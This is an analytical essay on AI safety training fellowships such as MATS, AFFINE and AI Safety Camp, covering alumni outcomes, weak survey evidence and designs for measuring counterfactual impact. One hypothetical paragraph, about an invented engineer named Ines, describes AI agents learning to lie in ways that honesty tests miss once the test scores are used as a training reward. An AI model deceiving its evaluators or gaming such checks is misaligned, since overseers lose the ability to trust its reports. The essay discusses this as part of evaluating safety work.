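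### Programmes built around thinking

A few programmes have dropped most of the technical training and asked participants to think about the problem itself. The AI safety company Conjecture ran one of the first, Refine, from August to October 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture thought mentoring in the field was concentrated on a few existing directions, so it meant Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. It looked for "relentlessly resourceful" people with unusual ways of thinking, and accepted five.

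Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which weren't radically different from established approaches, and one was still developing an agenda. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted more training before working on alignment. The organiser partly blamed recruitment, since advertising on effective altruism and rationalist websites had attracted similar people. He also thought he had spent too long discussing his own theories, and that participants should have started by surveying the field and looking for holes in existing accounts of the problem. Conjecture did not plan to run a second cohort.

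Refine may have done much better at teaching understanding. Several alignment researchers told the organiser that participants had a deep model of the problem by the end, and he thought all five did. However, some participants had already worked on alignment, and other researchers gave negative feedback. Even so, Refine suggests that interested people can learn the problem well in about three months of full-time work, and that having an original idea about it is much harder.

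PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, looks for new ideas by pairing researchers from fields such as biology and physics with mentors in AI safety for a summer. Refine's organiser thought PIBBSS had assembled a more diverse group than he had, but that it had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety ran a seven-month fellowship only for academic philosophers. They already knew how to analyse arguments. But philosophers need publications too, and the fellows wrote papers, for example on how to design an AI system that lets people shut it down.

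Ngo's MATS stream for people happy just to think was meant to remove that pressure, but when he described it he didn't yet know how it would turn out. He later mentored at AFFINE, a seminar that applied the same idea to all its participants. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the problem. Thirty people, most with a scientific or technical background, met at a chateau near Prague from late April to late May 2026.

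The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but according to AFFINE, they didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that the seminar was for ambitious theory, and not to attempt anything they could make significant headway on in a month. So removing the requirement to produce output may not be enough for people who have spent years in schools and jobs that reward it.

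Participants also taught one another. AFFINE had too few good mentors to rely on them for everything, so it built an app in which people could offer to explain a topic or ask someone to explain it. This is a promising way to teach understanding, because someone who explains an argument to a sceptical listener soon discovers which step they can't defend. Participants who wanted to work in governance or public communication rather than research told the organisers that the seminar had been much more useful to them than events on governance.

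A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. These are again self-ratings, and the organisers, though pleased with them, warned against taking such numbers seriously. They most wanted people to think freely, which they said they couldn't measure. They also admitted that the seminar should have had a clearer purpose from the start, introduced the hardest problems earlier and scheduled fewer events.

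We can't learn much from Refine or AFFINE about the fellows Lermen worries about. People who spend a month discussing alignment theory in the Czech countryside are already interested in it, and an engineer who had never thought about existential risk might learn much less there. A fellowship could test this by sending some of its incoming engineers to the seminar. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the seminar's fundraising page, put the minimum cost at $179,520 for about 35 people, or roughly $5,100 each. MATS spends more than twice as much per fellow every month on pay and computing.

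## Where do graduates go?

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. About 68% had published.

A 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. About 157 people must have received the survey, and 56 reported working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 people who didn't reply work on alignment, to 90%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who has left the field has less reason to answer a survey from the programme that trained them for it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share would be 57%.

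In January 2026, Kidd told Labenz that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had found permanent jobs in AI safety and that 98% were employed in some capacity. He said the 80% included some independent researchers with grants. Kidd considers this a fine outcome, and it may well be for the researchers, but a grant is weaker evidence that employers want MATS graduates. Some of those grants come from Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS.

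In its advertising for summer 2026, MATS said about 80% of all alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In another notice, MATS gave the same percentage only for alumni who graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because many of the 446 alumni were still in their extension at the time.

The narrower claim is also weak evidence about the people Habryka and Lermen worry about. The fellows Lermen met who seemed never to have thought about existential risk were in a later cohort than anyone who graduated before 2025. Many early fellows had known the arguments for years. If that is why they stayed in the field, more recent fellows may not stay at the same rate.

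### Five months after the extension

A smaller follow-up covered the 36 people MATS admitted to its funded extension, which ran from April to July 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of them responded. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. Six were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, though not in safety. Another who had aimed for one was unemployed.

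MATS considered the three unemployed alumni a partial failure of its support. It attributed such cases to weak backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in technical skill or research experience. In a separate survey of 16 fellows near the end of the extension, at least 60% worried about whether they were technically ready for the jobs they wanted. Some mentioned that top companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience. At least 60% were also unsure about their career direction, including which research agendas were most promising.

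This gives some support for selecting on technical skill. MATS does not list a poor understanding of existential risk among the obstacles. But fellows who lacked that understanding probably wouldn't notice, and employers who don't ask about it wouldn't reject anyone for lacking it.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. Its table of results by cohort covers 106 of them. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

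According to the table, about 86 of the 106 worked at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models, and about 101 worked at AI safety organisations. Someone on a company's safety team might be counted in both groups, but MATS's commentary says that only 50% to 80% or more worked at safety organisations. The table also lists 31 of the 33 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort and its extension as working at frontier companies, although they were still in the programme or had only just finished. These figures seem more likely to reflect an error in processing the answers than actual hiring, so neither employment column is usable.

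The publication figures are more reliable because MATS also tracks alumni papers independently of its survey. Among survey respondents from the winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25 cohorts, 49 of 63 (78%) reported a publication. The tracker lists a publication for 146 of 199 people from the same cohorts (73%).

The commentary also misdescribes what alumni valued, saying that connections and a stronger CV dominated and that alumni named skills less often. In the table, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, about as many as the 30 who named a stronger CV. Another 24 named professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The commentary is right only if the last three figures are added together, which could count one person three times. The table does not list a better understanding of AI risk among the benefits.

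Kidd has said that MATS was preparing an updated analysis of its impact, but MATS doesn't seem to have released one. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS says its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will build a reliable record of fellows' careers and look for the factors that predict the best outcomes. The job starts by December 2026, so results are unlikely before 2027.

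### Who publishes

The tracker lists people under the last stage they took part in, which separates fellows who left after the main programme from those who stayed for the extension. These are the figures from MATS:

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
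| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

The winter 2026 fellows had had about six months to publish, while the summer 2024 fellows had had about two years, so the low figures at the bottom don't mean that fellows are getting worse. Comparisons within a row are fairer. In all four cohorts where some fellows stayed for the extension and others didn't, those who stayed were more likely to publish. Overall, 75% of them did, compared with 59% of the others. They had more time and support, but MATS had also chosen them partly for their research plans.

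It is unclear what share of the 2024 MATS extension group published peer-reviewed papers, because MATS gives conflicting figures. In one place it says that 75% of the group published something and that 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, or 43% of the group. In another it says that 57% of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper.

A publication count also doesn't measure what a paper is for. The paper on training models without human-labelled answers, which one critic thought mainly helped capabilities research, counts as much as one that exposes a serious danger.

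### Figures from other programmes

Other programmes advertise how many graduates find relevant work. LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a paper, reports 90%. Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, reports 70%. BlueDot reports 25% for its much shorter courses.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles listing one of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of these people were working in AI safety.

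| Source | Share | What it counts | People behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 78% | Alignment work, including independent research | 72 respondents of about 157 |
| MATS | 80% | Work directly in AI safety or security | Alumni from before 2025, number not given |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given |
| Talos Network | 70% | Moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety | 58 of 83 alumni, 2022–2025 |
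| BlueDot | 25% | "Impactful roles" within six months | Not given |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | about 80% | Working in AI safety, in Clay's judgement | 647 profiles |

The programmes attract different people, so these percentages can't be used to rank them. LASR Labs looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, while BlueDot's courses take 25 to 40 hours and attract many people who are only curious. A course could send far more people into the field than a fellowship, even if a much smaller percentage of its participants went.

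BlueDot's figure must also be based on a broad definition or cover only some of its graduates. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so a quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people, but 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025.

Talos gives the clearest denominator, but it arranges and pays for six-month placements at think tanks and public institutions. It doesn't say whether any of the 58 were still in those placements, and its figure would mean less if some were.

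Clay calls his 80% a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. His profiles include current participants as well as alumni, and people who have left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship. He also found that 11% of the people in his dataset had gone on to another fellowship (20% for ERA and 7% for MATS). These graduates are still training, so counting them as working in the field inflates the placement figure. One commenter saw nothing wrong with doing a second fellowship, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

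### How many go into capabilities research?

Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may do policy, security or other work that doesn't make models more powerful. His figure leaves out people who do capabilities research at smaller companies.

The 2024 survey found only one MATS graduate working on capabilities and about 35 employed in alignment. More recently, someone at MATS said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. The ratios may differ because the cohorts changed, the definitions differed, or people in capabilities jobs were reluctant to answer the survey. Both figures suggest that a small minority of graduates go into capabilities research, though the exact share is unclear.

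The line between safety work and capabilities work is blurred. Kidd told Labenz that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models safer, but it also made them much more useful, helped produce ChatGPT and drew more money into the field. Kidd is unsure whether that work advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thinks somebody else would soon have done it.

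Suppose Ines, the invented bank engineer, joins the safety team at an AI company and builds automated tests that catch agents lying about whether they finished a task. Her colleagues then use the test scores as a reward in training. The agents either become more honest or learn to lie in ways the tests miss. In both cases, they finish more tasks and sell better. Her job title hasn't changed, and Clay's method would count her as working in safety throughout.

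### Does the ratio matter more than the total?

One defender of fellowships argued that they could do good even if half their graduates went into capabilities research. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the totals would be 10,500 and 1,500, improving the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The defender considered an even split very pessimistic.

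The objection is that danger depends on how far capabilities have advanced, and the programme has advanced them. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With the original numbers, that takes ten years, during which safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. The extra graduates shorten the time to about nine and a half years but increase the safety work to about 14,300 researcher-years.

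The programme has therefore gained 43% more safety work but lost nearly six months. That is a good result if more people can do more safety work at once, as they can when testing models. It is a much worse result if safety depends on things that take time however many people work on them, such as passing laws, or on a few deep ideas that build on one another. People who share Wentworth's view of the field should therefore find the ratio argument much less convincing than people who think the field mostly needs more workers.

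The ratio is also very easy to improve. With these starting numbers, a programme improves it whenever more than one graduate goes into safety for every ten who go into capabilities. A programme that sent 100 people into safety and 900 into capabilities would improve the ratio to 9.9:1. In the model, that programme would add less than 1% to the safety work and bring the danger forward by ten months.

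MATS has made a similar argument by comparing individuals. It once estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, most of whom work on things that matter little, such as image generation. In the later comment, MATS put the break-even point at around one safety researcher to 100 capabilities researchers, though it accepted that one to ten was reasonable. At eight safety jobs for each capabilities job, the benefit of MATS far outweighs the harm on any of these estimates.

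But a graduate who joins a frontier company may advance capabilities more than a typical capabilities researcher does. Nobody has measured how much more, or how many typical researchers each safety graduate offsets. Suppose the graduate at the frontier company advances capabilities as much as 50 typical researchers do. Eight safety graduates who each offset five would offset only 40, so the programme would do net harm, but it would do far more good than harm if each offset 100.

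Some critics would also count some people on the opposite side of the ratio. One argued that work on controlling today's models can let companies build more powerful ones without solving the harder problem of what a far more capable system should aim at. Another counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of efforts to draw people into the field, which would probably make those efforts strongly harmful so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of people taking the problem seriously. He still found it plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

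Habryka would judge a programme partly by whether it sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. A job on a leading company's safety team could therefore count against a programme, even though it raises the programme's advertised placement rate.

### Start-ups that sell training environments

Some people from in and around the safety field have gone into business selling training environments to AI developers. A training environment is a simulated task for reinforcement learning, such as fixing a program, with an automatic way of scoring the result. Tests for dangerous behaviour have much the same parts, so someone who has learned to build them can also build training environments.

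Mechanize, whose founders came from the research group Epoch AI, sells such environments. Kidd thinks AI safety start-ups can rarely do significant harm because so much effort already goes into advancing AI. But he has wondered whether Mechanize and another company, Calaveras, are exceptions. In 2023, MATS said it did not aim to help founders whose projects made AI easier to sell without reducing existential risk.

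MATS advertises that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It doesn't explain how it decides which start-ups count as AI safety. A company that sells developers honesty tests to use in training, for example, could reasonably be counted or left out.

### Does understanding at entry predict a graduate's career?

No published dataset appears to link fellows' understanding of existential risk when they entered a programme to what they did afterwards. None of the application features in MATS's analysis of later publications measures that understanding. The risk-ranking score was introduced with the summer 2026 cohort, whose members have only just finished the main programme.

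Mentors rated earlier MATS fellows on AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, so MATS could start by comparing the ratings of fellows who stayed in safety with those of fellows who left for capabilities research. The second group would be small. If 4.5% of the 218 MATS profiles in Clay's dataset belong to people at frontier companies outside safety teams, that is about ten people. Comparing ten people with 200 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The ratings also partly reflect mentors' general impressions.

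MATS could run a better test with its summer 2026 applications. It could grade the nearly 2,000 written risk explanations now, including those from people it rejected, and look up the applicants' careers in 2028. If 4.5% had gone into capabilities research by then, that would be about 90 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between their average grade and that of the other applicants. Language models wrote some of the explanations, so MATS would have to exclude those or accept a less precise result.

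## Do programmes cause these careers?

Ines, the invented bank engineer, wanted to spend her career reducing existential risk before she applied to any fellowship. If she gets a place and joins a safety team, the programme will count her as a success, even if the team would have hired her anyway. A placement percentage therefore doesn't measure the programme's counterfactual impact, which is what matters and is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.

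Around September 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters checked whether any programme had tried to measure its effect on participants' careers. She is an evaluation specialist, new to AI safety and with no stake in the programmes. She audited what 17 of them had published, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI tools to find the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

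| What a programme could publish | Programmes that had |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 of 17 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 of 17 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| Warnings about method beside the headline figure | 2 of 17 |

The audit covers only published work. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact internally and in detail several times, but never released the investigations. The audit's count of 17 also includes a slight overlap, because Thomas-Walters counted both Kairos and two programmes it runs.

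She found that the organisations with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of at most $300,000 a year, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd objected that the camp did so because its fundraising was going badly, and that MATS has more money than any of the others and tries to share a lot of data. MATS does publish far more about its admissions than other programmes do, but it has not published what happened to the applicants it rejected.

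### Selection that looks like an effect

Fellowships pick able, motivated people, many of whom would have done well anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the fellowship helped. Economists face the same problem with elite colleges, whose graduates earn more. *Elite Schools and Opting In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compared people who had applied to similar colleges and found that, among men, the apparent earnings benefit of attending a more selective college disappeared.

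In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway. MATS might then be reporting the results of its selection as effects of the programme.

The 30% figure is a good reason to want a comparison group, but it is weaker evidence than it looks and can't replace one. Someone who believed MATS was her only way into the field would have had the best reason to come unpaid, and some of the other 70% may have been just as committed but had rent to pay.

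Confusing selection with effect could also lead a programme to admit the wrong people. The table compares two invented kinds of applicant.

| | Work in safety without a place | Work in safety with a place | Careers changed per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already committed to safety | 85% | 90% | 5 |
| Skilled but undecided | 20% | 45% | 25 |

A programme that judged itself by its placement rate would admit the committed applicants and report a rate of 90%, but it would change five times as many careers by admitting the undecided ones. If a place raised the undecided group's rate only from 20% to 22%, admitting the committed group would produce both a higher placement rate and more changed careers. Programmes know roughly what share of their fellows enter these careers (the third column), but nobody has published evidence of what share would have done so without a place (the second).

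### Who else would have got the job?

Even if Ines would not have got her safety job without the fellowship, the field gains little if the employer's next choice was just as good. Thomas-Walters therefore counts a placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have got the role and nobody equally good would have filled it.

The runner-up may take another safety job and displace someone else, who displaces a third person, until somebody at the end of the chain leaves the field. If the number of jobs is fixed, the field gains the difference between what Ines contributes and what that last person would have contributed. It gains more if an employer creates a post for her or she starts an organisation.

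80,000 Hours believes the best candidate is often significantly better than the second-best, because few of the hundreds of applicants for some jobs have what the employer wants. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* disagrees, arguing from similar numbers that employers with 300 to 500 applicants per post probably pass over many people as capable as the one they hire. Both could be right about different jobs. A team that needs a senior manager may have no acceptable runner-up, while one that turns away promising juniors because it lacks supervisors probably has several.

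The published evidence doesn't go much further. In April 2026, Weronika Żurek collected what she could find for her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and warned that in many cases the only sources are outdated or unreliable. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. She found only one organisation that came close to this, 80,000 Hours, which had noted 15 placements in which the employer was not otherwise considering the person it hired.

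Programmes can also help employers without changing who works in the field. For example, a fellowship's judgement might save a hiring manager two weeks of interviews, even when the same person would have got the job anyway. Thomas-Walters agreed when a commenter raised this, and thought employers could estimate what the search would have cost them.

### The evidence for an effect

Supporters of field-building often cite Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours says that over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the figure as 60%, and counts only projects that Coefficient Giving's own team was funding. Respondents listed their top four influences without prompting.

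Still, respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, and it accepts that this may have brought its grantees to mind. The survey also went to people who were working in the field or seemed likely to, so it would have missed most people who attended a programme and then lost interest. And respondents who named an influence weren't necessarily saying that they would have done something else without it.

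The survey provides little evidence about fellowships in particular. Respondents named university groups far more often than MATS. 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences, but only 2% named the machine-learning bootcamps run by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. MATS and the bootcamps were small and new, so their low numbers don't show that they failed. But the 60% is mainly evidence for student groups, careers advice and conferences.

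MATS has asked its alumni more directly. Of those with a publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Of those who reported on speed, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The 78% figure combines "possibly" with "probably", so it doesn't show how sure people were. The question is also about a particular paper. A fellow who joins a mentor's project on lie detection would not have written that paper without MATS, but might have written a different one.

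Founders' accounts are more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he had time to develop an agenda and found his first colleagues. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thinks his organisation's research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. Both founders say what MATS changed, and Hoogland's modest claim suggests he thought about the question.

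Hobbhahn also credits personal grants, start-up funding and people who urged him to try, so MATS doesn't deserve all the credit for Apollo. He was doing safety research on a grant before he joined the programme. A study that measured only whether fellows ended up in AI safety would therefore find no effect on him, although MATS may have helped create an organisation that employs many other people.

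Some estimates are based on an assumed effect. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now work full time on AI safety, and if the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The same calculation gives about 20 careers at 2% and about 500 at 50%. Nobody has measured the percentage, and it may be hard to measure now because so many people in the field have taken a BlueDot course that few similar people remain to compare them with.

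### The AI Safety Camp assessment

Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to estimate how many researchers AI Safety Camp had produced. They looked up 101 people who had attended its fourth to sixth rounds. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or related fields. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

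They also surveyed participants from every round and got 24 replies. Four people called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. The assessment's final estimate was 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

The cost per new researcher depends heavily on that rate. The organisers proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. At 5% to 10%, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. The assessment's summary and the camp's fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, both give the middle of that range, $12,000 to $30,000. At 1.6%, each would cost $37,000 to $187,000.

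Arb was not a disinterested judge, since two of its directors had attended the camp, and the assessment names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton, who did the investigation, had expected virtually everyone to be heading for AI safety already, and was surprised to find clear exceptions. His method is much better than asking only satisfied alumni, but it still relies on a judgement about what eight people would otherwise have done. With 101 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 15%. The estimate also describes a short programme for beginners, and Arb could find no similar estimate for MATS.

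### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares people who scored just above a programme's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so if those just above do much better afterwards, the programme is the most likely reason. Experienced researchers' ratings of juniors are noisy, so a tiny difference in score means very little, which helps the comparison.

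The method has worked well in education. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) compared students who barely got into public universities in Texas with students who barely missed. Getting in made the typical borderline student 12 percentage points more likely ever to earn a bachelor's degree, and eventually raised their earnings by 8%. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* applied the method to something much closer to a fellowship, a Dutch grant that sends young researchers abroad for up to two years, with the evaluation committee's ranking as the score.

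For AI safety, Thomas-Walters would look at which applicants were working full time in the field 18 months after the admissions decision and which had published. Both are largely visible online, so no survey would be needed. Programmes already hold the application scores, but they would need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis, to use them for a new purpose.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff in MATS's composite score would be a poor way to estimate the fellowship's effect. In summer 2026, MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams, but mentors then rejected most of those people. MATS also let some applicants through without the required score. Suppose people just above the cutoff were 10 percentage points more likely to get a fellowship than people just below it, and the fellowship made a safety career 15 points more likely. The share of people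 going into safety careers would then differ by 1.5 points between the two groups, and detecting that difference would take over 17,000 people in each.

The streams' ranked lists offer a more promising comparison group. Streams ranked 189 people that summer, and 126 of them got offers. At least one mentor had been willing to consider each of the other 63. They would probably be slightly weaker than the fellows, which would make MATS look more effective than it is, but by far less than a comparison with rejected applicants in general.

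Some rejected applicants try again, which would still complicate the comparison. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 applicants that summer who had applied before. Other rejected applicants go to a different fellowship, so a small difference between the groups might mean that MATS has good substitutes, not that fellowships are useless.

Rejection can also discourage people. Organisers of an introductory effective altruism fellowship knew of only about three rejected applicants who had later become involved in their group, all after reapplying and getting in. If rejection discourages people from getting involved, some of the gap between fellows and narrowly rejected applicants exists because rejection set those applicants back.

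### Kidd's objections

Kidd says that the main goal of MATS is to get people into AI safety as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get there. He expects AI to reach human level within a few years. If only five years remain, someone who starts a year sooner works for five years instead of four, which is 25% more. Thomas-Walters replied that the time to a first job is easy to observe, so researchers could compare it between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection. Kidd's claim, like a claim about hiring, needs a comparison group. Someone who would have found a safety job in six months but instead spends nine at MATS has saved no time, though she may have done useful research there.

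Kidd also argued against a stronger proposal, from a commenter with a background in global health, to choose one MATS cohort at random from among the best applicants. He said that mentors are volunteers and MATS's main clients, that the best of them will work only with the best people, and that MATS can't make them accept anyone else. The most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he thinks every cohort counts.

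These are serious objections to a fully random cohort but not to a retrospective study of past applicants. Such a study wouldn't require mentors to take anyone, and people who applied for summer 2024 have already had two years to find jobs. The global health commenter worried that a programme could analyse its data privately and publish only favourable results. Thomas-Walters would prevent this by publicly registering the outcomes and analysis beforehand. Whoever classified people's careers would not know who had been a fellow.

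Kidd doubts that evaluators without expertise in AI safety strategy could judge the results. He points out that people in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was good or bad for safety. One critic replied that measuring a programme's effect is a different skill from knowing what is good for AI safety. The critic is right about the first step, because evaluators can find out whether someone has a safety job without taking a view on alignment. Kidd's objection matters much more when they have to judge whether the job does any good.

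A harder problem is that the most important fellows may be far above the admissions cutoff, so a near-miss study would leave them out. Someone who works on ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said the programme exists mostly for the best 3 participants out of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined.

Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the likeliest to succeed without help, so a programme may change more near the cut-off. That is plausible for getting into the field, but less so for what people do once they are there, as Hobbhahn's case shows. Suppose one fellow in a cohort of 60 is worth as much as the other 59 together. If the programme makes her 10% more effective, it adds the equivalent of 5.9 ordinary researchers. If it makes each of the others 15 percentage points likelier to enter the field, it adds 8.9. The two effects are similar in size, but a near-miss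 study would detect only the second. Thomas-Walters accepts that such a study would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not necessarily whether the programme should exist.

### How many people a study would need

Suppose half of the near misses end up in AI safety, and a fellowship raises that to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

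n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.50)²

which comes to 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167. The number rises steeply for smaller effects:

| Share in AI safety without and with a fellowship | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 |
| 50% and 65% | 167 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |

MATS makes about 120 offers per cohort, so one cohort is too small to detect even the 15-point rise reliably. A study of the 126 people with offers in summer 2026 and the 63 without would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Combining two such cohorts would raise that to roughly 80%, and MATS runs three a year. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends, though a pooled study couldn't show which programmes worked.

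A study that was too small could do harm if people misread it. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. A funder who saw "no significant difference" might conclude that the fellowship did nothing, even though the data would be consistent with a 15-point effect.

### Why this would not settle whom to admit

Even a large near-miss study would show only a fellowship's average effect on borderline applicants, not whether a place does more for people who understand existential risk or for people with stronger technical skills. To find that out, researchers would have to measure the effect separately for each type of applicant. If a fellowship raised safety employment from 50% to 65% among applicants with good understanding and not at all among the rest, detecting the difference would take about 340 accepted and 340 rejected applicants with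 good understanding, and as many without it.

Employment is also the wrong outcome to measure for this question. Critics of MATS worry that skilled fellows take safety jobs and then work on things that don't matter, and counting jobs would make those fellows look like successes.

A better design would make understanding and skill compete for the same places:

1. Every finalist takes two tests, one of conceptual understanding and one of technical skill. Two people mark each test without seeing the other's marks or the applicant's name.
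2. Each mentor picks the fellows they are sure about. These people stay out of the experiment.
3. For the remaining places, the mentor names pairs of applicants they would be equally happy to take, one stronger on understanding and the other on skill.
4. A coin toss decides who in each pair gets the place.
5. Two years later, judges assess the work of everyone in the pairs, including those who lost the toss, without knowing who had been a fellow.

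This would answer Kidd's objection, because no mentor would have to supervise someone they didn't want. It would also protect the outstanding fellows he most wants to keep. Losing a place to a coin toss may feel unfair, but one commenter argued that it is acceptable if the ranking is mostly noise and applicants know the rules in advance. The commenter also suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had been good enough, which would give them some of the prestige of a fellowship without the training.

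The judges have to look at the losers as well, because comparing fellows only with one another could give the wrong answer. Here are some invented average scores for the quality of people's work, out of 10:

| | With a place | Without a place |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger on understanding | 7 | 6 |
| Stronger on skill | 6 | 3 |

Suppose an applicant with better understanding would do work worth 7 with a place and 6 without one, while a more skilled applicant would do work worth 6 with a place and 3 without. If the first applicant gets the place, their combined total is 7 + 3 = 10. If the second gets it, the total is 6 + 6 = 12. The programme should take the more skilled applicant, even though the other would do better work as a fellow, because the other would do nearly as well without the place. Different numbers could just as easily favour the applicant with better understanding.

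The experiment would be slow. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.5 between the average totals would take about 250 pairs. At 30 coin tosses per cohort, MATS would need three years to recruit them and two more to get the last results. Three programmes of that size could recruit enough pairs in one year. Kidd has suggested a quicker measure, in which experts assess the research fellows produce by the end of the programme. The people who lost the toss would then have to submit something too.

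Choosing the judges would be the hardest part. Someone who shares Wentworth's view of the field might give a competent paper on today's models a 2, while one of MATS's empirical mentors would give it an 8. The panel should include both, and the study should report their marks separately. If the theorists gave higher marks to the applicants with better understanding and the empirical researchers gave higher marks to the more skilled ones, a programme would still have to decide whose idea of good research to trust.
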